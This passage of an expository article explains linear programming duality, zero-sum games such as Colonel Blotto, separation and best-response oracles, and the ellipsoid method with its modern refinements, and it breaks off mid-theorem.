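# Separation oracles, best responses and the ellipsoid method: linear optimisation over implicitly described polytopes

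## Linear programmes, polytopes and zero-sum games

Linear programming maximises or minimises a linear function of several variables subject to linear inequalities. Ordinary software can handle thousands of inequalities, but in many problems their number grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so there are too many to list. Many of these problems can still be solved with a separation oracle, a subroutine that takes a point and either confirms that it satisfies every inequality or returns one that it violates. The ellipsoid method, which Leonid Khachiyan turned into an algorithm for linear programming in 1979, can use such a subroutine instead of a list. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver (1981), in *The Ellipsoid Method and Its Consequences in Combinatorial Optimization*, proved that a fast algorithm for separating points from a set yields a fast algorithm for optimising over that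 set, and vice versa.

Many linear programmes in game theory have too many constraints to list. A player dividing troops among battlefields, or guards among targets, may have millions of plans, and each plan adds an inequality to the opponent's programme. But finding a best reply to a known opponent's strategy is often easy, and in many games that is enough to compute an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by switching alone.

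### Linear programmes and their duals

Consider the problem of maximising 3x₁ + 2x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, x₁ ≤ 3 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0. A point that satisfies all the inequalities is feasible, and a programme is feasible if it has at least one such point. The point (3, 1) is feasible and gives an objective value of 11. Checking points one by one cannot prove that 11 is the maximum, because there are infinitely many, but combining the constraints can. Three times the first constraint gives 3x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 12, and since x₂ ≥ 0, the objective is at most 12. Twice the first constraint plus the second gives 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 11, so 11 is the maximum.

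Finding the best such mixture is itself a linear programme, and Charikar (2013) introduces the dual this way in *Game Theory and Linear Programming*. The multipliers y₁ and y₂ must be non-negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. The mixture's coefficients must be at least as large as the objective's, which requires y₁ + y₂ ≥ 3 for x₁ and y₁ ≥ 2 for x₂. The resulting bound is 4y₁ + 3y₂, which the dual programme minimises. The minimum is 11, at (2, 1).

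In general form, which von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, sets out, the original or primal programme is

maximise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b, x ≥ 0,

where cᵀx stands for c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … and each row of the matrix A holds the coefficients of one constraint. The dual is

minimise yᵀb subject to yᵀA ≥ cᵀ, y ≥ 0.

Each primal constraint corresponds to a dual variable and each primal variable to a dual constraint, so a programme with few variables and a huge number of constraints has a dual with few constraints and a huge number of variables.

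Weak duality means that any feasible y gives an upper bound on the value of any feasible x: cᵀx ≤ yᵀAx ≤ yᵀb. The first inequality uses the dual constraints and x ≥ 0, and the second uses the primal constraints and y ≥ 0. Strong duality is harder to prove. If both programmes are feasible, then some feasible x and y have equal values, so both are optimal by weak duality. The usual proof uses Farkas's lemma. If no x satisfies Ax ≤ b, then some nonnegative combination of the inequalities has zero on the left and a negative number on the right. The multipliers in this combination prove that the system is infeasible, and they can be useful in their own right.

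### Two ways to write down a polytope

The feasible points of the small example fill a four-sided region with corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4). The original problem described this region, which is a polytope, by inequalities. It can also be described as the convex hull of its corners, the set of all their weighted averages. Henk, Richter-Gebert and Ziegler (2017), in *Basic Properties of Convex Polytopes*, give as the main theorem of the subject that every bounded region cut out by finitely many linear inequalities is the convex hull of finitely many points, and the reverse. It follows that a linear function always reaches its maximum over a polytope at some corner, since its value at any other point is a weighted average of its values at the corners, and an average cannot exceed the largest of the values averaged.

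A polytope's inequalities and its corners describe the same set, but one list can be far longer than the other. The cube in d dimensions, the set of points with every coordinate between −1 and 1, has 2d inequalities but 2ᵈ corners, one for each way of choosing +1 or −1 in every coordinate. The cross-polytope (in three dimensions, the octahedron) reverses this. It is the convex hull of the 2d points that have a single coordinate equal to +1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere, and it has 2ᵈ inequalities, ±x₁ ± x₂ ± … ± x_d ≤ 1, one for every pattern of signs. For both shapes, the two counts are 6 and 8 in three dimensions, but 100 and about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ in fifty.

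Every inequality in the cross-polytope's long list is also necessary, since removing any one would admit a point outside the polytope. For any sign pattern in d ≥ 3 dimensions, the point whose coordinates are those signs divided by d − 1 violates the inequality for that pattern, because the left side equals d/(d − 1). It satisfies all the others, because changing one or more signs reduces the left side to at most (d − 2)/(d − 1).

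### Zero-sum games

A two-player zero-sum game is a matrix of numbers. The row player picks a row, the column player simultaneously picks a column, and the column player pays the row player the entry where they meet. Rows and columns are the pure strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, and the usual assumption is that the opponent may know the distribution but not the draw. Lecture slides from Duke University use this game, with the row player's payoffs shown:

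| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | −1 |
| Bottom | −2 | 1 |

With pure strategies only, the row player can guarantee no more than −1 (by playing Top) and the column player can hold the loss to no less than 1. Randomising closes that gap. Suppose the row player plays Top with probability p. Against Left the expected payoff is p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, and against Right it is −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p. Write U for the payoff that the row player can count on. The problem is then a linear programme in two variables, p and U:

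maximise U subject to 3p − 2 ≥ U, 1 − 2p ≥ U, 0 ≤ p ≤ 1.

One expression rises with p and the other falls, so the best p makes them equal, which gives p = 0.6 and U = −0.2. As before, combining the constraints proves that no other p does better. Adding 0.4 times the first to 0.6 times the second cancels the terms in p and leaves −0.2 ≥ U. The multipliers are also a mixed strategy for the column player. Playing Left with probability 0.4 gives the row player an expected payoff of exactly −0.2, whichever row is played.

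The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that the largest payoff the row player can guarantee equals the smallest payoff to which the column player can hold the row player. This common number is the value of the game. The two players' linear programmes are duals of each other, so the theorem follows from strong duality. Von Stengel recounts that when George Dantzig explained his early ideas on linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, he got an "eye-popping" lecture on duality in return, and von Neumann conjectured that duality and his own theorem were equivalent. The converse, that the minimax theorem implies strong duality, was harder to prove. Dantzig's 1951 proof has a gap, as he acknowledged, and von Stengel gives a repaired proof. Computing equilibria requires only the reduction from games to linear programmes.

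For a larger game the maximin programme looks the same. Let p_x be the probability of the row player's pure strategy x, and h(x, y) the payoff when x meets the opposing pure strategy y:

maximise U subject to Σ p_x = 1, p_x ≥ 0, and Σ p_x h(x, y) ≥ U for every opposing pure strategy y.

The programme needs constraints only for the opponent's pure strategies. The row player's payoff against a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs against the pure strategies in it, so at least one of those gives the row player a payoff no higher than the mixture does. For the same reason, every mixed strategy has a pure best response, meaning a pure strategy with the highest expected payoff against it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In a zero-sum game, a pair is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each strategy is optimal in its player's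 programme. For general two-player games, however, finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for the complexity class PPAD, which computer scientists widely take as evidence that no fast algorithm exists.

### When nobody can write the list

Émile Borel introduced the Colonel Blotto game in 1921. Two colonels each divide a pool of troops among several battlefields without seeing the other's division. The colonel with more troops on a battlefield wins it, and the payoff is the number of battlefields won, perhaps with weights. Each division of 20 troops among 10 battlefields corresponds to an arrangement of 20 troops and nine dividers in a row, so there are C(29, 9) = 10,015,005 pure strategies. If both colonels have 20 troops, the payoff matrix has about 10¹⁴ entries. With 100 troops and 20 battlefields, a single colonel has roughly 4.9 × 10²¹ pure strategies, and the matrix is too large to write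 out.

Ten tables describe the game itself completely, though. There is one for each battlefield, giving the payoff for every pair of troop numbers from 0 to 20, and together they hold only 4,410 numbers. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most a constant times a fixed power of the length of its input. Linear programmes can be solved in time polynomial in the length of the written-out programme. That does not help here because the natural input is the tables, and just writing out the programme takes a number of steps exponential in their length.

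Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016), in *From Duels to Battlefields*, reduced the number of variables. The total payoff is a sum over battlefields, so a mixed strategy's expected payoff depends only on the probability that it sends j troops to battlefield i, for each i and j. These probabilities form the strategy's marginal vector, which has 210 entries for 20 troops and 10 battlefields. The marginal vectors of all mixed strategies form the strategy polytope, whose corners come from the pure strategies.

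The programme now has 211 variables, counting U, and still more than ten million payoff constraints, one for each opposing division. It must also specify which lists of 210 numbers are marginal vectors. Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016), in *Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game*, point out that it is not enough to require that the probabilities add up to 1 on each battlefield and that the expected total equals the number of troops. Suppose there are two troops and two battlefields, and that battlefield 1 gets one troop for certain while battlefield 2 gets none or two with probability one half each. These marginals meet both requirements, but whenever battlefield 1 has one troop, battlefield 2 must have exactly one, so no mixed strategy has them. Excluding every such list in the general game takes exponentially many inequalities if the marginals are the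 only variables.

### Oracles

An oracle is a subroutine that an algorithm can call without knowing how it works. By convention, each call counts as one step and each answer must have polynomial length. If an algorithm takes polynomially many steps under this convention, replacing the oracle with a polynomial-time subroutine gives an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm.

Three oracles matter for a polytope K, and more generally for convex sets (sets that contain the line segment between any two of their points).

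- A separation oracle takes a point y and either confirms that y lies in K or returns a vector c with cᵀy larger than cᵀx for every x in K.
- A membership oracle takes a point y and returns only yes or no.
- A linear optimisation oracle takes a vector of weights c and returns a point of K at which cᵀx is largest.

A separating vector always exists when y lies outside K. *Feasibility, optimization, and separation* (Farina, 2024) proves this by finding the point of K nearest to y and taking the hyperplane through that point perpendicular to the line joining it to y. How hard the vector is to compute depends on how K is described. If K is given as a list of inequalities, separation means checking them one at a time, which takes time proportional to the length of the list, while optimisation requires solving a linear programme. If K is given as a list of corners, optimisation means evaluating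 cᵀx at each corner and keeping the largest value, while separation requires solving a linear programme.

A polytope described by a long list of inequalities can still have a fast separation oracle. A point lies in the cross-polytope if the absolute values of its coordinates sum to at most 1. Otherwise, the signs of the coordinates are the coefficients of a violated inequality (a zero coordinate may take either sign). In fifty dimensions this takes about fifty additions instead of 10¹⁵ inequality checks. The cube is just as easy to optimise over, despite its 2ᵈ corners, because setting each coordinate to +1 or −1 to match the sign of its weight gives the maximum.

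Colonel Blotto has no such one-line trick, but it does have a best-response oracle, which takes the other player's mixed strategy and returns a pure strategy with the highest expected payoff against it. The oracle looks promising for the payoff constraints, because the constraint that a proposed strategy violates most corresponds to the opponent's best response. It is less clear how the oracle could rule out impostors, since it returns good plans but has no obvious way to test whether 210 given numbers come from any plan or mixture of plans. Other games raise further doubts, because the oracle may be only approximately correct, the payoffs may admit no short marginal vector, or there may be more than two players. When can a best-response oracle replace the missing list of constraints?

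## The ellipsoid method, from the 1970s to the exact oracle algorithms of 2026

The ellipsoid method maintains an ellipsoid (the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse) that contains the unknown set. It queries the separation oracle at the centre and, if the centre is outside the set, uses the oracle's answer to find a smaller ellipsoid that still contains the set. Eventually either a centre lies in the set or the ellipsoid's volume is so small that the set must be empty.

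The ellipsoid method grew out of an elegant but impractical idea. In 1965 Anatoly Levin in the Soviet Union and Donald Newman in the United States independently proposed searching a convex region by testing its centre of gravity. A failed test gives a plane through that point with the answer on one side. Each side holds at least 1/e of the volume, so the test discards at least that fraction, about 37 per cent. But nobody knows an efficient way to compute the exact centre of gravity of a region with many faces. David Yudin and Arkadi Nemirovski in 1976, and Naum Shor in 1977, avoided this problem by enclosing the remaining region in an ellipsoid, whose centre can be read directly from its formula.

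The ellipsoid method was developed in the 1970s to find approximate minima of convex functions. Khachiyan's 1979 algorithm runs the same procedure with enough precision to solve linear programmes exactly. In *On finding exact solutions of linear programs in the oracle model*, Dadush, Végh and Zambelli (2026) credit Khachiyan with the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programmes with explicit rational data.

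### One cut

Let K be a convex set in n dimensions, with n at least 2. Suppose that K lies in the ball of radius R around the origin and that, unless it is empty, it contains some ball of radius r. An ellipsoid with centre z is the set

E(z, Q) = {x : (x − z)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (x − z) ≤ 1},

where Q is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. The square roots of the eigenvalues are the lengths of the half-axes. The method starts from the ball, so z = 0 and Q is R² times the identity matrix. It then repeats these steps:

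1. Query the oracle at z. If z lies in K, stop.
2. Otherwise the oracle returns a separating vector c. Keep the half of the ellipsoid where cᵀx ≤ cᵀz, since K lies entirely in it.
3. Replace E(z, Q) by the smallest ellipsoid that contains this half:

g = Qc / √(cᵀQc)

z′ = z − g/(n + 1)

Q′ = n²/(n² − 1) · (Q − 2/(n + 1) · ggᵀ)

The vector g runs from the centre to the point of the ellipsoid where cᵀx is largest, at the far end of the discarded half. The centre therefore moves directly away from that point, by 1/(n + 1) of the distance between them.

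If the current ellipsoid is the unit disc in the plane and the oracle returns x₁ ≤ 0 as a valid inequality for K, then n = 2, Q is the identity, c = (1, 0) and g = (1, 0). The new centre is (−1/3, 0) and the new matrix is 4/3 · diag(1 − 2/3, 1) = diag(4/9, 4/3), so the half-axes are 2/3 and about 1.155. The area is multiplied by √(4/9 · 4/3), or about 0.77.

The new ellipse covers the left half of the disc. A point belongs to the ellipse if 9/4 · (x₁ + 1/3)² + 3/4 · x₂² is at most 1. For a point of the disc, x₂² is at most 1 − x₁², so this expression is at most 1 + 3/2 · x₁(x₁ + 1). In the left half, x₁ lies between −1 and 0, so the added term is never positive and the expression is at most 1. The ellipse also contains points outside the half-disc. It reaches x₁ = 1/3, beyond the cut, and a height of 1.155, outside the original disc. Its area is 2.42, compared with 1.57 for the half-disc.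 The ellipsoid method includes extra area like this at every step so that the region can always be described with a centre and a matrix.

If the oracle next returns the cut x₂ ≤ 0 at the new centre, the formulas give the centre (−0.33, −0.38) and the matrix diag(16/27, 16/27), so the ellipse is a disc again, with radius 0.77.

### Counting the queries

Any ellipsoid is a stretched and shifted unit ball, and stretching multiplies all volumes by the same number. It is enough, then, to measure the shrinkage for the unit ball cut at x₁ = 0. The new half-axis is n/(n + 1) along x₁ and n/√(n² − 1) in each of the other n − 1 directions, so the volume changes by the factor

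n/(n + 1) · (n²/(n² − 1))^((n − 1)/2).

The inequality 1 + s ≤ eˢ gives a simpler bound. The first factor equals 1 − 1/(n + 1), which is at most e^(−1/(n + 1)). The term in brackets equals 1 + 1/(n² − 1), which is at most e^(1/(n² − 1)), so raising it to the power (n − 1)/2 gives at most e^(1/(2(n + 1))). The product is therefore at most e^(−1/(2(n + 1))).

After t cuts the ellipsoid therefore has at most e^(−t/(2(n + 1))) of the starting volume. A ball of radius r has (r/R)ⁿ of it. If K contains such a ball, the ellipsoid can never become smaller than that, and so

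t ≤ 2n(n + 1) ln(R/r).

This is the O(n² log(R/r)) bound on oracle calls, which depends on the number of variables n and the radii R and r, but not on the number of constraints.

The bound is less useful in small cases. The Blotto programme with 20 troops and 10 battlefields has 211 variables. If R/r were a million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the bound would be about 1.2 million calls, compared with roughly ten million payoff constraints, which is few enough to list explicitly. With 100 troops and 20 battlefields there are 2,021 variables, and for the same R/r the bound rises to about 113 million calls, while the number of constraints rises to 4.9 × 10²¹.

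### Cutting on the objective

So far the method only finds a point of K. To maximise a linear function wᵀx over K, it needs one more kind of cut. When the centre z lies in K, the method records z and keeps only the half of the ellipsoid where wᵀx ≥ wᵀz, because no point in the other half gives a larger value of wᵀx. The update formulas are the same, with c = −w.

The small programme of the previous section asked for the maximum of 3x₁ + 2x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, x₁ ≤ 3 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0. Its answer is 11, at the corner (3, 1). Starting from the disc of radius 4, the method behaves like this:

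| Query | Centre | Result | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | feasible | 0 |
| 2 | (1.11, 0.74) | feasible | 4.81 |
| 3 | (1.85, 1.23) | feasible | 8.01 |
| 4 | (2.34, 1.56) | feasible | 10.15 |
| 5 | (2.67, 1.78) | violates x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 | |
| 6 | (3.71, −0.01) | violates x₁ ≤ 3 | |
| 7 | (2.53, 1.46) | feasible | 10.52 |

Four consecutive objective cuts turn the disc into a thin ellipse with half-axes of 7.1 and 0.79, which is why the sixth centre is so far off.

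To see that the recorded values must approach the maximum, let W be the difference between the largest and smallest values of wᵀx on K. Shrinking K towards its best point by a factor θ between 0 and 1 gives a copy with θⁿ times the volume of K, in which every point has a value within θW of the maximum. Once the ellipsoid has less volume than the copy, some cut must have removed a point of the copy. The oracle's cuts never remove a point of K, so this was an objective cut, made at a feasible centre with a higher value than the removed point. The best recorded value is therefore within θW of the maximum. Setting θ = ε/W gives accuracy ε after about 2n(n + 1) ln(RW/(rε)) queries.

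In the example, the argument guarantees an accuracy of 0.5 after 31 queries. The run above reached that accuracy after seven, but the method can't detect this because it isn't given the maximum, 11.

A second way to optimise is binary search. Each step tests whether any feasible point satisfies wᵀx ≥ γ, then raises γ if one does and lowers it if none does. Objective cuts achieve the same result in a single run of the ellipsoid method.

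### Where the two radii come from

The method uses R, the radius of a bounding ball, to construct the first ellipsoid. It uses r, which gives a lower bound on the volume of K if K is nonempty, to determine when to stop. Without that lower bound, a long run of failures could mean that K is empty or only that it is very small. For a polytope, both R and r can be computed from the bit length.

Suppose every inequality has integer coefficients and takes at most φ bits to write, where φ is called the facet complexity. At each corner of the polytope, n of the inequalities hold with equality, so Cramer's rule gives each coordinate as a ratio of two determinants. These determinants are at most 2^(nφ) in absolute value, so the polytope lies within √n · 2^(nφ) of the origin.

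The lower bound on volume comes from the same fractions. A polytope with positive volume has n + 1 corners that do not lie in a common hyperplane, and these span a simplex, the n-dimensional version of a triangle. The volume of the simplex is a determinant of the corners' coordinates divided by n!. This is a nonzero fraction with denominator at most n! · 2^(n(n + 1)φ), so the volume is at least the reciprocal of that number. Comparing this bound with the volume of the starting ball gives O(n³φ) oracle calls.

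The only thing that matters about the inequalities is the length of the longest one. The cross-polytope in fifty dimensions has about 10¹⁵ of them, but each is a row of fifty coefficients equal to +1 or −1. Similarly, a game may have an enormous number of payoff constraints, each containing only a couple of hundred fairly small numbers.

The number of oracle calls must depend partly on the size of the numbers in the linear programme. Dadush and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can solve every linear programme given by a separation oracle with a number of calls that depends only on n, even if the polytope is full-dimensional and the oracle always returns one of its facets. The plane provides some intuition, since a polygon can have any number of sides, the oracle returns one of them per call, and the best corner may lie between any two adjacent sides.

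The formula for g contains a square root, so a computer cannot evaluate it exactly. Theoretical versions of the algorithm round each number to polynomially many bits and enlarge each ellipsoid slightly so that the rounded version still covers K. The ellipsoids then shrink slightly less at each step, but the form of the bound is unchanged.

### Flat polytopes

Many polytopes have no volume. The strategy polytope of the Blotto game with 20 troops and 10 battlefields consists of vectors of 210 probabilities. The probabilities for each battlefield add up to 1, and the expected total number of troops is 20. These 11 equations confine the polytope to at most 199 dimensions, so no 210-dimensional ball fits inside it. The centres of the ellipsoids will generally never land in it.

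Khachiyan relaxed every inequality aᵀx ≤ b to aᵀx ≤ b + ε, which thickens a flat polytope. If x satisfies the original inequalities, every point within ε/2^φ of x satisfies the relaxed ones, since no coefficient vector is longer than 2^φ. Relaxing an infeasible system could make it feasible, but Farkas's lemma gives an ε small enough to prevent that. If the original system has no solution, the lemma gives nonnegative multipliers that combine its inequalities into 0 ≤ −1. By Cramer's rule, these multipliers can be chosen so that their sum is at most (n + 1) · 2^((n + 1)φ). Applied to the relaxed system, the same multipliers give 0 ≤ −1 + ε times their sum, which is still a contradiction if ε is smaller than the reciprocal of that bound.

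The trick requires the algorithm to check a point against the relaxed list. An oracle for the original polytope does not allow this, because it may return an inequality that the point violates only slightly, without showing whether the point violates another by a large amount.

Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver, whose 1981 theorem made the method matter far beyond explicit linear programmes, made use of this flatness. They let the ellipsoids shrink well past the size at which the method would have found a point in a full-dimensional polytope. The last ellipsoid is then extremely thin in some direction, and K lies in a narrow slab across it. The slab only approximates a hyperplane, and the vector giving its direction has many digits. But the corners of K have fractional coordinates with bounded denominators, so a hyperplane with small integer coefficients that comes close enough to every corner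 must contain them all. If it missed a corner, its equation would be off by at least one over that corner's common denominator. For example, an ellipsoid whose shortest axis points along (0.70712, 0.70709) suggests a hyperplane of the form x₁ + x₂ = constant.

Finding the small integers behind such a vector is a problem of simultaneous Diophantine approximation, which means approximating several real numbers by fractions with a common, not too large, denominator. The lattice basis reduction algorithm that Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and Lovász published in 1982 does this in polynomial time. Once the method has the hyperplane, it continues within that hyperplane, with one variable fewer, and repeats the process at most n times.

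### From a nearby point to the exact corner

The ellipsoid method returns a point whose value is nearly optimal, but an application may need the optimum itself. For a polytope, the exact optimum can be recovered because the coordinates of its corners are fractions, and two different fractions with denominators up to D differ by at least 1/D². Suppose that a coordinate of the optimal corner has a denominator of at most 100 and that the method returns 0.33331, with an error known to be below 0.00005. The only such fraction within that distance is 1/3. The continued fraction algorithm, which is over two thousand years old in its essentials, finds it quickly.

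For this to work, the returned point must be close to one corner. Every feasible point is a weighted average of corners. Suppose the best corner's value exceeds every other corner's by at least some margin. Then in any point whose value is within ε of the maximum, the other corners have a total weight of at most ε divided by that margin, so the point is close to the best corner when ε is small enough. The bit length gives a lower bound on the margin, because corner values are also fractions with bounded denominators.

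The seventh query in the table is an example. All corners of that region have integer coordinates, and any feasible point whose value is within 0.5 of 11 has both coordinates within 0.5 of (3, 1). Rounding (2.53, 1.46) to whole numbers gives (3, 1).

The argument fails when two corners are both optimal, because the method may return a point halfway between them, and rounding its coordinates would give a meaningless result. The standard fix is to add a term to the objective that is too small to reverse any strict preference between corners but large enough to break every tie.

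Rounding can also apply to the data instead of the answer. András Frank and Éva Tardos showed in 1987 how to replace an objective that has very long coefficients with one that has short coefficients and ranks the corners the same way. If the entries of A and b are integers no larger than B, the time for optimising behind an oracle then depends on n and log B, but not on the length of the original objective's coefficients. For families such as minimum-cost matchings, where the entries of A and b are small, the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on the size of any number in the input.

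All of this depends on the corners of a polytope being rational. The ellipsoid method also works on curved convex sets, but there the exact answer may be irrational, so rounding cannot recover it. *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility* (Elder, 2026) gives two semidefinite constraints, with coefficients 1 and 2, whose only common solution is √2. A semidefinite constraint requires a matrix with variable entries to have no negative eigenvalue. Deciding exact feasibility for systems of such constraints is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given integer, and whether that can be done in polynomial time is a longstanding open problem.

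### Cutting with fewer queries

In the worst case, a query removes no more than about half of the remaining volume, so any algorithm needs on the order of n log(R/r) queries to shrink the region from a ball of radius R to one of radius r. The ellipsoid method needs n times as many, because each new ellipsoid also covers points that have already been ruled out. With 211 variables, each cut removes about 0.24 per cent of the ellipsoid's volume, whereas a cut through the centre of gravity would remove at least 37 per cent of the region. In the Blotto illustration above, with R/r at a million, the centre-of-gravity method would need at most about 6,400 queries instead of 1.2 million, if the centres could be computed.

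Later cutting-plane methods get most of that saving. They keep a polytope made of a modest number of the cuts and query a point that is easier to compute than the centre of gravity but nearly as central. Pravin Vaidya's 1989 method, which queries a point called the volumetric centre and drops cuts that no longer matter, needs O(n log(nR/r)) calls. After that, researchers worked on reducing the arithmetic between calls. In 2015 Yin Tat Lee, Aaron Sidford and Sam Chiu-wai Wong brought it down to about n³ operations in total, times a power of a logarithm. Haotian Jiang, Lee, Zhao Song and Wong removed the surplus logarithms in 2020. Dadush and colleagues give the 2020 bounds as O(n log(nR/r)) calls and O(n³ log(nR/r)) operations, and report that the number of calls is optimal up to a constant. The method uses about n² operations per call, and there is evidence that this may be optimal too.

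These solvers are approximate, in that they either return a point of K or report that K contains no ball of radius r. Until recently, anyone who wanted an exact answer still relied on bit-length bounds and lattice reduction.

Dadush and colleagues give bounds that depend on the geometry of the constraints instead of their bit length. Their algorithm finds an exact optimal solution with O(n² log(n/δ)) oracle calls and O(n⁴ log(n/δ) + n⁵ log log(1/δ)) arithmetic operations, where δ measures how close the constraints are to being degenerate. A first version appeared in 2022, and the full paper dates from June 2026.

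The number δ belongs to a set of vectors v₁, v₂, … and is the largest value for which

‖Σ λᵢvᵢ‖ ≥ δ · max |λᵢ| ‖vᵢ‖

holds for every linearly independent selection of the vectors and all multipliers λᵢ. In geometric terms, take any independent selection and measure the angle between one vector and the subspace that the others span. The sine of that angle is never below δ. For the cube, whose constraint vectors point along the axes, all these angles are right angles and δ is 1. Two constraints whose boundaries are nearly parallel make δ small, which fits the intuition that their intersection is hard to locate. The bound for optimisation uses a slightly larger set of vectors, in which each constraint vector carries its right-hand side as an extra coordinate.

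Vectors whose entries have many digits do not necessarily form small angles, and two vectors with thousand-digit entries can be exactly perpendicular. Vectors with small integer entries cannot form very small nonzero angles, so log(1/δ) is at most polynomial in n and the facet complexity. The algorithm is therefore always polynomial in the usual sense. For integer entries up to B, the bound becomes O(n³ log(nB)) calls for any objective.

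The definition of δ also explains how an approximate solver can lead to an exact answer. The algorithm rewrites the problem so that all right-hand sides are zero, then runs the approximate solver, which returns either a feasible point or an approximate proof that none exists. Such a proof is a list of the oracle's vectors with positive weights that are not small but whose weighted sum is nearly zero. If the vectors were linearly independent, the inequality above would keep the sum away from zero. So when the sum is small enough compared with δ, the constraints must be linearly dependent, and the algorithm can draw exact conclusions from that dependence. This takes about n times as much work as the approximate method.

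The algorithm has conveniences that the older exact methods lack. It needs neither a bounding ball nor advance knowledge of δ. It also returns a dual solution, with positive multipliers on at most n of the constraints the oracle supplied. In a zero-sum game the dual solution is the other player's optimal mixed strategy, so this is the second half of the equilibrium and not just a receipt. (If K may be unbounded, the algorithm needs a further oracle for the directions in which K goes on for ever.)

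The oracle must return an inequality from the system itself, whereas the classical theory allows any separating hyperplane. This rules out some oracles, but it causes no difficulty for the payoff constraints of a game, because a best response picks out exactly one of them.

For explicit programmes, some algorithms use a measure like δ that depends only on the constraint vectors, not on the right-hand sides. Dadush and colleagues also prove that this is impossible when the constraints are available only through an oracle, at least for any measure that stays the same when a constraint vector appears twice.

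### Why hardly anyone runs it

*Linear Programming III*, a set of Princeton University lecture slides, gives the ellipsoid method's running time on an explicit programme with m constraints and L bits of input as O(mn³L) operations on numbers of O(L) bits, and adds, "This is a theoretical result. Do not implement."

The advice is sound because the ellipsoid method, unlike most algorithms, can hardly do better in practice than its worst-case bound. Each central cut shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by a fixed factor. The method may find a feasible point early, as in the table, but it cannot prove that nothing better exists until the volume is small enough. Each step also updates a full n × n matrix. For the Blotto programme with 2,021 variables, 113 million steps of about four million operations each add up to about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations, excluding the oracle calls. The arithmetic also needs many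 digits of precision because the ellipsoids become long and thin.

Practitioners solve explicit programmes with the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the polytope, or with interior-point methods, which move through its interior. For programmes with too many constraints to list, they usually solve a version with only a few, use the oracle to find a constraint that the solution violates, add it and solve again. Applied to the dual, this procedure is called column generation. It has no polynomial guarantee in general, but it usually finishes quickly. The ellipsoid method is used to prove that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and finding a good one is a separate task.

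### A strongly polynomial algorithm, for programmes somebody can write down

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Khachiyan's algorithm, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, is only weakly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations may grow with the number of bits in the data. Changing a coefficient from 3 to 3.000000001 may make the ellipsoid method search for longer, even though the numbers of variables and constraints stay the same. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on those two counts. Stephen Smale placed the existence of such an algorithm ninth on his list of mathematical problems for the twenty-first century, and Dadush and colleagues still called the question "wide open" in June 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's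 AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, the linear programming paper runs to 58 pages, the algorithm is deterministic, and OpenAI formalised the key claims in the proof checker Lean.

A companion paper ruled out another approach to the same goal. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, reports that OpenAI released the two results together. The conjecture held that any two corners of a polytope are joined by a path whose number of edges is polynomial in the dimension and the number of facets. Because it is false, no simplex method that visits only exact corners can run in polynomial time. Huiberts points out that this matters little to people solving linear programmes in practice. The smallest counterexample has a dimension of 10 to the power 10¹⁹, and real simplex codes slightly perturb the bounds as they run. Huiberts and colleagues had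 already proved that this variant runs in polynomial time.

Elder describes the new linear programming algorithm as one for explicit programmes, in which A, b and c are all written out. The preprint extends it to minimising a convex quadratic function over a polyhedron, and to certain problems with a single curved constraint. The number of operations is polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints. That bound is no use for the larger Blotto game, which has too many strategies to list.

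The result also cannot be extended in full to oracles, because it is a theorem that no deterministic algorithm has a number of oracle calls bounded by a function of n alone. A bound in terms of a milder quantity than bit length, such as δ, remains possible, as does a strongly polynomial algorithm for a special family of polytopes.

Some algorithms combine the two lines of work. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for two-player games on a graph with any fixed number of positions where the move is random. One step, adapted from OpenAI's work, requires minimising a convex function that is a sum over an exponentially large pool of terms. Lu, Xiao and Fang sort the pool into polynomially many groups of terms that behave alike, which lets them compute a separating inequality without listing every term. They then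 use the classical method for optimising with a separation oracle. The running time of that method depends on the bit length of its input, which would normally prevent the algorithm from being strongly polynomial. To avoid this, they first replace the input with short integers that preserve the outcome of every relevant comparison, an approach similar to that of Frank and Tardos, so the bit length in the subroutine no longer depends on the size of the original numbers.

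Replacing the objective with a shorter one does not help in the same way for a zero-sum game accessed through an oracle, because the objective of the maximin programme is already just the single variable U. The payoffs appear in the constraints, where their length contributes to the facet complexity and their geometry affects δ.

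## The equivalence of separation and optimisation, 1981

The ellipsoid method turns a separation oracle into an algorithm for optimisation. In the Blotto game, a best-response oracle already optimises over the strategy polytope, because it finds the most valuable division of the troops for any table of values. But the maximin programme also needs a separation oracle, to reject points outside the polytope. The 1981 theorem of Grötschel and colleagues shows that either kind of oracle can be built from the other, so the best-response oracle is enough.

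### The theorem

The exact version concerns rational polytopes. A rational polytope here is a full-dimensional polytope P in n dimensions, together with an interior point and a number T. Every coordinate of the interior point and of every corner must be a fraction whose numerator and denominator are at most T in absolute value. For any class of rational polytopes, the following two statements are equivalent:

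- Some algorithm solves the separation problem for every polytope in the class, in time polynomial in n, log T and the length of the query point.
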